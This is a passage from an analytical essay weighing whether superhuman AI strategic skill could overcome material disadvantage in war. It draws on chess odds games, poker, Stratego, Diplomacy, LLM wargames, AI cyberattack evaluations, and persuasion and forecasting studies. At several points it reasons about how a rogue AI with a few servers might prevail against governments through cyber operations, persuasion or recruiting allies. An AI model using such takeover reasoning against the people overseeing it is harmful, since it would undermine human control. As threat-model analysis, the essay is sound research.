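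In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games against Leela, which played without its queen while the human played without a knight. By the usual piece values, the human had 36 points to Leela's 30. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong won the prize after several other grandmasters had failed. He had a losing score on his first day but won by 20 points to 14, and said that practice against the queen-odds program had helped. Napoleon's enemies also needed several defeats to find a method that worked, but Xiong could start each new game with the same pieces, however many he had lost in the last one.

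Kaufman estimates from the Jerusalem games that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with Leela at rook odds in slow games, and about 2600 at knight odds. The rook estimate fits the results well, but the knight estimate is less certain because it relies on only two slow games in Jerusalem and an older match against a weaker version of Leela. If Leela with all its pieces is about as strong as Stockfish 14, a rook makes up for roughly 1,150 Elo points at slow time limits and a knight for roughly 950.

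Kaufman runs the programs on his own computers and promotes the project, so he has an interest in impressive results. But the games are public, and he also publishes the defeats.

### Time to think

Leela's performance rating was 2909 in its blitz games with grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, although it played at about the same speed in both. Kaufman attributes the difference of about 600 points to the humans, who play much better when they have time. Ordinary estimates put the gap between human blitz and slow chess at about 500 points, so he suggests that time matters even more in odds games.

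The extra 100 points may not be real. The blitz opponents were elite grandmasters, while many of the Jerusalem opponents were untitled players who accepted early draws. In Leela's games against titled players alone, the gap is 2909 minus 2417, or about 490 points, close to the ordinary estimate. Either way, the main finding is that an extra rook wasn't enough for Nakamura in blitz, but may be enough in slow games for an International Master rated 300 or 400 points below him.

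In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objects that blitz and bullet games prove little because players make silly errors in them. Kaufman agrees that Leela would perform several hundred points lower at long time limits, and he thinks a strong grandmaster playing blitz is not very different from a 2200 player with half an hour. On that view, blitz results are evidence about skill against a weaker opponent.

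Whether war is more like fast or slow chess depends on who sets the pace. A government that has months to consider its response to a rogue AI is more like a player in the slower Jerusalem games. French headquarters in May 1940 was closer to a blitz player, because it took days to react to German moves that took minutes to order. A strategist that can force quick decisions therefore faces a weaker opponent, in addition to having a faster army.

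### Why complicated positions favour the stronger player

A human with an extra rook would beat even the best program if he made no mistakes. Leela's wins therefore depend on human errors, and its advantage is in creating positions where errors are likely. In Jerusalem it kept many threats on the board, and the losers usually overlooked a deep tactical point. One serious error made the game close, and Leela then usually won because its opponent made several smaller ones.

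Even with an extra rook, the human winners had to play very precisely. Lichess calculates an accuracy percentage from how closely a player's moves match Stockfish's judgement. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. These figures are a little circular, since a player who throws away his lead gets a low accuracy for doing so, but they still show how small the margin for error was.

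Long games give the human more chances to slip. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela often closed the position, so that its opponent could make progress only by giving back some material. It took more than 70 moves on average to beat it. Suppose that a player has a 2 per cent chance of a losing mistake on each move. His chance of surviving 70 moves is about 24 per cent. If extra time halves the risk on each move, his chance rises to about 49 per cent. (Real mistakes are not independent, because a difficult position can produce several in a row.)

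Exchanges have the opposite effect, because they leave the program fewer ways to cause trouble. The five human wins in Jerusalem came from players who traded pieces to reach winning endgames. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela within about nine tries when it started without its bishops and knights, which are worth 12 points. Near the end, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. He guessed that he would have lost if it had started without its queen and one knight, also worth 12 points, because it would have had two more pieces.

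His guess fits the earlier comparison between a general with 50,000 men and one with 50. In chess, the number of pieces seems to matter as well as their total value, because each piece adds possible plans and threats.

### Engines against engines

The results of games against humans also depend on when people choose to play, how tired they are, what they learn, and whether they run short of time. Hintze avoided these complications by playing Stockfish 11 against itself in *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, a 2022 preprint without peer review. He created 420 versions of the player by combining 20 search depths, from 1 to 20 moves ahead, with 21 handicaps, from no missing pieces to a missing queen, bishop and knight. Every version played every other 18 times from randomly chosen starting positions, and Hintze estimated their Elo ratings from the results.

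The more valuable the missing piece, the more a version's rating fell, but the fall was smaller for versions of the program that searched more deeply. So greater skill made up for some of the lost material even without human errors, a clock or any deliberate attempt to set traps. One reason is that versions that search deeply draw more games, which gives a player with less material a way to avoid defeat.

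This seems to contradict Kaufman, who thinks a missing piece matters less among weak players. The likely explanation is that a shallow Stockfish makes different mistakes from a weak human. A child with an extra knight may leave it where the opponent can take it on the next move. A program that looks even one or two moves ahead seldom does this, so it can keep the extra piece and use it. If this explanation is right, the value of extra material depends on the kind of mistakes a player makes as well as on the player's rating.

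Hintze's numbers call for some caution. He had to fit several curves to turn his results into realistic ratings, and a missing bishop and pawn came out as a bigger handicap than a missing rook, which contradicts the usual piece values. He calls the results "a well-informed hypothesis". They also come from a program that chooses its moves assuming the opponent will make the best reply, so they don't measure how much exploitative play could add.

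### From chess to war

In one respect the chess results understate the power of superhuman skill, because an advantage in material is more decisive in chess than the same ratio of troops is in war. By the usual values, a side without its queen faces odds of only 1.3 to 1, less than the nearly two to one that Napoleon overcame in February 1814. But an extra queen would decide almost every game between two equally good masters, whereas attackers in the Italian engagements that Fain studied usually had at least 1.5 times as many troops and won just over half. A fair comparison would match advantages that are equally decisive between equal opponents. Nobody knows what superiority in troops or industry would correspond to a queen, though it would certainly be more than 30 per cent more soldiers.

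The online games make Leela look stronger than it is, because players choose their own handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing may stay at the same handicap. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem event avoids most of this problem, and the rook was worth much more to the humans there than it was online.

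Leela also had far more practice than a military strategist could get. Its networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of human players, which were built from records of real games with the same rules. No such collection exists for wars. An AI strategist might learn about human errors from history, simulations or ordinary conversation, but the chess results don't show how well that knowledge would carry over to war.

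Chess leaves out much of what decides wars. Both players see the whole board, so the weaker side cannot hide an attack or bluff about its strength. Neither player can win over enemy pieces, and the only way to replace lost ones is to promote pawns. In war, production favours the side with more factories, which can lose an army through a blunder and raise another. Alliances may favour the better strategist. Cortés, for example, gained most of his army through alliances he made after landing.

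Below a certain level of material, skill can't win a chess game. A player with only a king can't checkmate, and adding a single bishop or knight doesn't help. An AI confined to a few servers might be in that position, unless it could recruit from the other side, which chess doesn't allow.

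## Games with hidden information and military wargames

Chess players can see every piece on the board, but a commander can hide his army and keep the enemy guessing about his plans. Weisiger's claim that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time depends on this difference. In game theory terms, his unpredictable opponents use *mixed strategies*. They choose at random among several plans, each with a set probability, so that no single reply always defeats them.

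In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can expect to beat a player who picks each option at random a third of the time. But if he picks rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the rounds and loses 30 per cent, an average gain of 0.1 points per round. The opponent would be ahead after 100 rounds about 87 per cent of the time, and after 1,000 rounds almost always.

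The perfectly random player follows a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only his own. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that in an even two-player game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium will not lose on average. In most games, unlike rock-paper-scissors, players can make plain mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, and an equilibrium player profits from these without predicting them.

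Weisiger's limit therefore applies in full only to an opponent who mixes the right plans in the right proportions. Randomness alone is not enough, since a poker player who tosses a coin to decide whether to bluff will bluff too often and lose money. How much a superhuman strategist could win depends on how far real opponents fall short of ideal play, and games can measure that.

### Poker: a small edge and a lot of luck

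Computers overtook professional poker players within a few years. In 2015 four professionals beat a program called Claudico. Two years later its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which plays the more popular six-player game. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which created it with Facebook, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

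Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand, according to Discover Magazine's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. The big blind is a compulsory bet, here 100 chips. Facebook AI says that at a dollar a chip this is about $5 a hand or $1,000 an hour, which professionals consider a decisive margin. Darren Elias, a professional who played against Pluribus, told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that humans try to do the same but most cannot randomise consistently.

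Pluribus played the same strategy against everyone and, unlike Leela in its odds games, did not try to exploit particular opponents. Its winnings therefore came from mistakes that would lose money against any sound player.

Even a decisive margin in poker is hard to detect over a short period. Claudico lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands, nearly twice the rate at which Pluribus won, yet after 80,000 hands the result was only borderline statistically significant. Researchers could measure Pluribus's smaller edge in fewer hands because they corrected for the luck of the cards. If the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of ten big blinds, a player with Pluribus's edge would be ahead only about 53 per cent of the time after an hour of 200 hands, and about 94 per cent of the time after 100,000 hands.

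To play that many hands, he must also be able to survive his losses. A standard approximation for the chance of eventually going broke is:

e^(−2 × edge per hand × bankroll ÷ variance per hand)

With 100 big blinds and no way to get more, a player with this edge who kept playing for the same stakes would go broke about 91 per cent of the time. With 5,000 big blinds, he would go broke less than 1 per cent of the time. A small edge per encounter is therefore worth much more to a great power with large reserves than to an AI with a few servers, which might not survive its first defeat.

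### Stratego: hidden armies

Luck plays a smaller part in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns the rank of an enemy piece only when that piece fights. In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash reached a top-three ranking on the games website Gravon, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It played at an expert level, but the best humans were still better.

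They no longer are. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe a program called Ataraxos that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It works as follows:

1. The program plays 163 million games against itself, starting from scratch, and learns how to arrange its pieces and how to move them.
2. A second neural network learns from such games to guess the identity of hidden pieces from what the player has seen.
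3. Before each move, the program imagines many possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces and plays out each candidate move against them.
4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, and then picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

The last step keeps Ataraxos unpredictable. The program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran player calls the best ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one, a score of 85 per cent. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

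The match with Niemeijer also tested Weisiger's expectation that motivated adversaries would find blind spots in a new military AI. Niemeijer had three weeks for the match, received $100 for each win, and knew that the program would not adapt to his play, but he won only one of the twenty games. Twenty games may be too few to find a weakness, and war allows more kinds of trick than Stratego does, but the result counts against the idea that a clever human will quickly find a way to beat such an AI.

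Weisiger is right that hidden information helps the weaker player. By the Elo formula, Magnus Carlsen would score about 2 per cent against Stockfish at chess, whereas Niemeijer scored 15 per cent against Ataraxos at Stratego. Sokota and colleagues point out that good Stratego play requires a lot of randomness, so strong players lose to weaker ones more often than in chess. But part of the difference in scores may be due to chess programs having had decades longer to improve.

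Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, requires even more bluffing and risk-taking. Ataraxos played four 50-game series of Barrage against three of the four top-ranked players and won every series.

### Generals.io and StarCraft II: armies that grow

Stratego players start with all the pieces they will ever have. In Generals.io, an online game, armies grow with the territory each player holds, and players see only their own squares and the neighbouring ones. When armies meet, their units cancel out one for one. A player wins by finding and capturing the enemy's base.

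Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered a program in the public two-player rankings of Generals.io for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 88 per cent of its games against the lowest-rated group of human opponents and 70 per cent against the highest-rated. It beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Each player can make only one move every half-second, so the program could not win by moving more often than a human.

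Part of its skill was inferring what was hidden. In practice games, one component of its neural network seemed to track the likely position of the enemy base. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, this component identified the correct block of the map on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. The absence of an attack is one possible clue, because the army of an enemy that started nearby might already have arrived.

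Mithraaaa, whom the game's players regard as the best ever, won 26 per cent of his games against the program. With the same chance in every game, he would win a best-of-seven match about 8 per cent of the time. It takes tens of thousands of poker hands to identify the better player reliably, but only a handful of Generals.io games. A war is a single contest containing many decisions, and we can't tell from these games how many poker hands or Generals.io games it is equivalent to.

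StarCraft II is a real-time game on a much larger scale, with economies, scouting and many types of unit. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players, but it did not surpass the best professionals. It trained against a league of opponents, including programs meant to find weaknesses in the others. The Generals.io program reached the top by playing only against its current self, though in a far simpler game. Because AlphaStar's result is old, it is weak evidence of what current methods could achieve.

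### Diplomacy: winning with allies

With three or more players, following an equilibrium no longer protects a player from losing. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each seller correctly calculates a different one, they may still end up next to each other.

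In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, promise to support each other's armies, then move at the same time. A program that trains only against copies of itself may learn habits that human allies do not share. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such program was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several humans, even though the players could not talk to each other.

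Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, combines planning with a language model trained on messages from human games. It played in an online league whose other players did not know it was a program. In 40 games it scored 25.8 per cent on average, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero finished second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

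Cicero was therefore strong but did not clearly surpass the best humans. It was largely honest with the player it was talking to, in a game where people often lie, and it did not plan for how a conversation might affect a relationship later. Its language model was small by current standards, and negotiations lasted only five minutes per turn, so longer games with current models could turn out differently. Still, the result suggests that strategy takes more than skill in two-sided contests. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico with the help of Tlaxcalan soldiers, whom a program trained only to beat copies of itself might never have recruited.

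| Game | Program | Opponents | Length | Result | Better than the best humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-player poker | Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals | 10,000 hands | 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands | Yes |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | Pim Niemeijer | 20 games | 85% | Yes |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' program, 2026 | Mithraaaa | 256 games | 74% | Yes |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | Rated online players | Online ranking | Above 99.8% of players | No |
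| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | 82 league players | 40 games | 25.8% (equal share 14.3%) | Not shown |

These results count against the optimist reading, since superhuman players gained a clear advantage in even contests despite bluffing, guesswork and luck. They do not show how much material that advantage could replace, because the programs were never made to start with much smaller forces than their opponents.

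### Language models in simulated crises

Military wargames look more like war than Stratego does, but they provide much less evidence about superhuman skill. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Under the rules, a side won either by knockout or by the balance at the end.

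| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All games against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

No human played, so the results cannot show whether any model was better than a human strategist. They are also weak evidence about which model was best, because a player with an even chance in each game would win at least eight of 12 about one time in five. The ranking changed in games with a deadline, although those scenarios differed in other ways too. Payne is more interested in how the models reasoned than in which one won.

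The games offer a small test of unpredictability. Gemini's actions matched its announced intentions only half the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for the other two models, and it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. It won the fewest games. A mixed strategy protects a player only if the plans in the mix are good. GPT-5.2 did better by being predictable at first. In several games with a deadline, its opponents had learned to expect restraint and were unprepared when it suddenly escalated.

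Payne also summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. The study measured behaviour rather than skill, and a more aggressive player is not necessarily better or worse. Models have also changed a great deal since.

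*WGSR-Bench* (2025) measured how often a language-model agent won across 16 scenarios on a computer wargame platform. The agent played against the platform's demonstration players, not human planners. It won about 41 per cent of its games on average, with 19 per cent against the red side and 63 per cent against the blue side. In one scenario it lost every game against red and won every game against blue. The forces in each scenario, or the quality of the two demonstration players, evidently mattered a great deal. Newer models might do better, but any test of strategic skill needs to have the strategist play both sides, or the results may reflect the strength of the army rather than the skill of the strategist.

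### Air Force trials of machine-made plans

The US Air Force has compared software with human staff at writing *courses of action*, which are plans for how the available units should carry out a task. In DASH-2, one of its 2025 trials, the software produced plans about 400 times faster than the staff. But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the plans would work, and quoted a general who said that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. According to a more positive account from Air University, the Air Force's own education institution, the software was about as accurate as humans after two weeks of development.

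In a third trial, held in September 2025 and described in the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans met the same standard. Human staff therefore needed about 40 minutes of work for each viable plan, compared with about one minute for the best system.

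The comparison favours the software in two ways. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several systems, while the human figures describe typical performance. Air Force training also does not usually cover the kind of scenario involved, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). A fairer test would set the best system against the best staff, after both had practised. The Air Force both ran the trial and supplied the figures.

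More importantly, a viable plan is one that the units could carry out, not necessarily one that would defeat an enemy. The trials measured speed and freedom from errors. Both can win battles, and slow headquarters hurt the French in 1940, but neither is much evidence of whether the software would choose a better place to attack than Manstein did.

### Winning the game or winning the war

Ataraxos could practise on 163 million games because a computer can reproduce the rules of Stratego exactly. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for many strategic problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, but nobody has one for war. In Stratego the program had to guess which enemy piece was where, but it knew which 40 pieces the enemy had. A general may face a weapon he has never heard of or an ally that joins the enemy halfway through a war.

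Without an accurate simulator, people have to measure something other than victory. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that rewarding a system for enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat the errors of past wars of attrition. Napoleon's four victories in February 1814 would score well by such measures, although he lost the war. In other evaluations, a judge decides whether a plan seems sound. *IFPV* (2026) notes that such checks may test only whether the text is plausible, and proposes simulating movement, weapon ranges and the chance of hitting a target instead. This would catch a plan that sends tanks farther than their fuel allows, but not show whether the enemy's government would surrender.

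Even explicit rules can reward an outcome that no government would want. In Payne's simulation, a knockout by nuclear strike counted as a win, and two games ended that way on the last turn before the deadline. A model that won this way had played well by the rules, but a real leader who did the same might see their own country destroyed.

A strong player can exploit this gap, as a 1981 tournament for a science-fiction wargame shows. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design his fleet. The human players favoured balanced fleets, but Eurisko chose a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships, and Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, but Lenat won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the rest. Eurisko had found the fleet that best suited the game's rules, but no real navy has adopted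 the design.

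## What a strategist could change that battle statistics hold fixed

Eurisko won its tournaments mainly through its choice of ships rather than how it manoeuvred them. A statistical model that took each side's fleet as given would have left out most of the program's contribution. Regressions on real battles are similarly limited when they hold the force ratio, technology and surprise fixed, because a good strategist may have created those advantages.

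### Credit for creating an advantage

Suppose that armies win 80 per cent of their battles when they outnumber the enemy two to one, and 20 per cent when the enemy outnumbers them two to one. An ordinary commander faces each situation half the time, so he wins half his battles. Another commander marches faster and scouts better, so he always arrives with twice as many men as the enemy. He wins 80 per cent of his battles, but he gets no credit in a model that controls for the force ratio, because the model predicts the same result for any commander with that ratio. In a ranking like Arsht's, each victory would add 0.2 to his score and each defeat would subtract 0.8. After 80 victories and 20 defeats his score would be zero, no better than an ordinary commander's.

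Statisticians call the force ratio a *mediator* in this example, because part of the effect of skill passes through it:

total effect of skill = direct effect + (effect of skill on the force ratio × effect of the force ratio on the outcome)

A regression that controls for the force ratio estimates only the direct effect of skill. In the earlier invented example, one standard deviation of skill improved the margin of victory by 0.22 standard deviations, and one of material improved it by 0.45. If each standard deviation of skill also improved the balance of material by 0.3 standard deviations, the total effect of skill would be 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.36. Skill would then explain about 13 per cent of the variance instead of 5.

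Leaving the force ratio out of the model would create a different error, because a general would get credit for every soldier his government gave him. A better model would control for the troops each side had in the area before the commanders made their choices. Napoleon would then get credit for catching a single corps at Champaubert. Even this model would give too little credit to a general who faced a small army because he had beaten it the month before.

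Battle statistics that hold technology fixed leave out little of what human generals do, because generals seldom invent weapons. An AI might direct the battle and also design the weapons, break into the enemy's networks and recruit allies. Much of this work is not generalship in the narrow sense, so the record of battles can't be used to estimate how much it would add.

### Copies and speed

The Trachenberg Plan worked partly because Napoleon could command only one army at a time. An AI could run as many copies as it had computers for, so it could direct every company as well as every army. Ferrara and colleagues' study of captains suggests that junior leaders can matter a lot, at least in preventing desertion.

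Copies of an AI strategist share the same training, so a feint that fooled one of them would probably fool them all. A group of human officers has this weakness to a lesser degree. Napoleon's marshals, for example, made different mistakes. The copies also need hardware and a way to communicate. If they run in a distant data centre, the enemy can jam the link. Running them on the vehicles requires enough computing power in each vehicle, and a copy that loses contact with the others has only the data from its own sensors.

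Faster decisions help until something else takes up most of the time. If an army needs two days to decide on a move and two days to carry it out, an AI that cuts the decision to an hour lets the army act almost twice as often. Cutting the decision further, from an hour to a second, saves only about one hour in 49, because the move still takes two days to carry out. If people have to check each plan, as an Air Force general expected after the 2025 trials, the checking may take longer than the planning.

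Speed should therefore matter most where nothing heavy has to move, as in missile defence, cyber operations and conversation. But some of the benefits of speed don't require a superhuman strategist. Warships already have guns that automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, and Weisiger expects many of the benefits to arrive well before artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Cyber operations

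A cyberattack can change the balance of material without a battle, for example by stopping an enemy's fuel deliveries. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

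Progress since then has been fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports results from May in which Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models then beat that trend.

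The models had an easy target, however. They started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

Defenders can also use these models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. They reported 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. Some of the increase may be due to a surge in spending on the search rather than a better model. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, widely used software whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. If defenders get a new model first and install the fixes quickly, an attacker with the same model may find little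 left to exploit.

The results still weaken the assumption that an AI strategist would only be a better general. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A system good enough to plan a war might therefore be good at cyberattacks even if nobody had trained it for them.

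### Weapons and production

Much larger claims about new weapons rest on much less evidence. The blogger TheZvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, mentions advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic weapon and things nobody has imagined. Such weapons could make past force ratios meaningless, as machine guns did against armies with spears. But battle records and games can't test a forecast about future inventions.

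A weapon also has to be manufactured after it is designed. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, not on designing the bomb. A better designer might have found a cheaper process, but would still have needed buildings, electricity and ore.

Building factories also takes time, during which the enemy may notice. A state with large factories could build thousands of weapons from a good design, while an AI with a few servers would have to persuade, pay or trick someone into building even one. Cyber operations and persuasion matter more for an AI in that position, because it can attempt both with the computers it already has.

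### How near people are to the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can greatly surpass people at forecasting or persuasion, two skills a strategist needs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI far outperforms people only in the few tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, as slow calculation does in chess. They think much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is unavoidable and trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

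If they are right, no strategist could be very far ahead of the best humans, at least in these two skills. That is one of the assumptions the optimist's argument needs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several AI models and human experts persuaded people in almost 19,000 online conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

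The AI models changed people's views more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested a version of the AI that had to write short messages at human speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Gap to the unrestricted AI (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
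| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | 0 |

When slowed to human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its advantage apparently came from how much information it could fit into a conversation, about 37 checkable claims at full speed compared with about 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

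This partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, because the AI was no better than a very good human when both had equal time and space. But they also argue that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here speed turned a tie into a clear win. A government negotiating by text message should expect the same disadvantage the human debaters had.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about people acting against their own interests, which the experiment did not test. The closest it came was a study in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this kind, with £20 at stake, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The donation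 results therefore don't show whether an AI could persuade a soldier to surrender his post.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A brief change of mind may be enough to get an ally to open a gate, but not to keep him in a long war. An AI could keep talking to him, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

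The forecasting results are closer to a draw. In spring 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best AI forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means a tie, the AI team scored −1.25, with an error range of −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, in 2025, the AI team scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI.

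On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang estimated that building the winner took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. Earlier that summer, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of an AI victory at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

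One cup is weak evidence, with only about fifty questions and human entrants who are not necessarily the world's best. Another comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, but the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and that the AI systems may be copying the market prices they see. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no entrant, including the superforecasters, clearly beat those prices.

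*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes too far in describing their predictions on forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. They predicted a near-tie with a team of professional forecasters, and nobody has tested whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. But their explanation, that human forecasters are close to the limit, looks weaker than it did in 2025. If it is right, AI should stop improving at about the level it has now reached. Astral Codex Ten expects this to become clear within two years.

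### Forecasts a general needs

Even an AI that beat every superforecaster on current tests might not be a good forecaster in war. A general mostly needs *conditional* forecasts, such as whether the enemy will move his reserves if the attack comes from the left. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

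A strategist also needs to know what effects his actions would have. Armies that send in their last reserves may lose more often than others, but that could be because they do so when they are already losing. A forecaster who learned only the pattern might advise a general to hold his reserves back. The Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

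Enemies also react to forecasts in a way that oil prices and elections usually do not. If Gamelin had learned that the Germans were counting on him to rush into Belgium, he could have stayed where he was. Some events may also be unpredictable for anyone, just as weather forecasts are no better than chance beyond about 15 days.

But a strategist can often do without the prediction. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter argues that an AI would make plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. Under the Trachenberg Plan, for example, each army knew what to do whether or not Napoleon came, so nobody had to guess where he would go next.

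### Weisiger's case

Weisiger makes the fullest argument that AGI would change war less than people expect. He considers a state using AGI against another advanced state. He accepts that AGI would bring real military benefits, and expects the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones to grow. But he thinks the advantage of getting AGI first would be too small to justify a secret race for it or a preventive war against a rival close to getting it. Apart from mixed strategies, his case rests on six obstacles.

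Modern firepower makes it dangerous to mass troops, and defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger argues that no amount of intelligence can "reason around a well-prepared defense"; an AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but they would still be heavy. This is persuasive for an attack on a fortified front, but a better strategist might attack before the defence is ready or somewhere else, as Germany did in 1940, or try to win without attacking at all. Weisiger also concedes that fast drone swarms might overwhelm defences that now seem secure.

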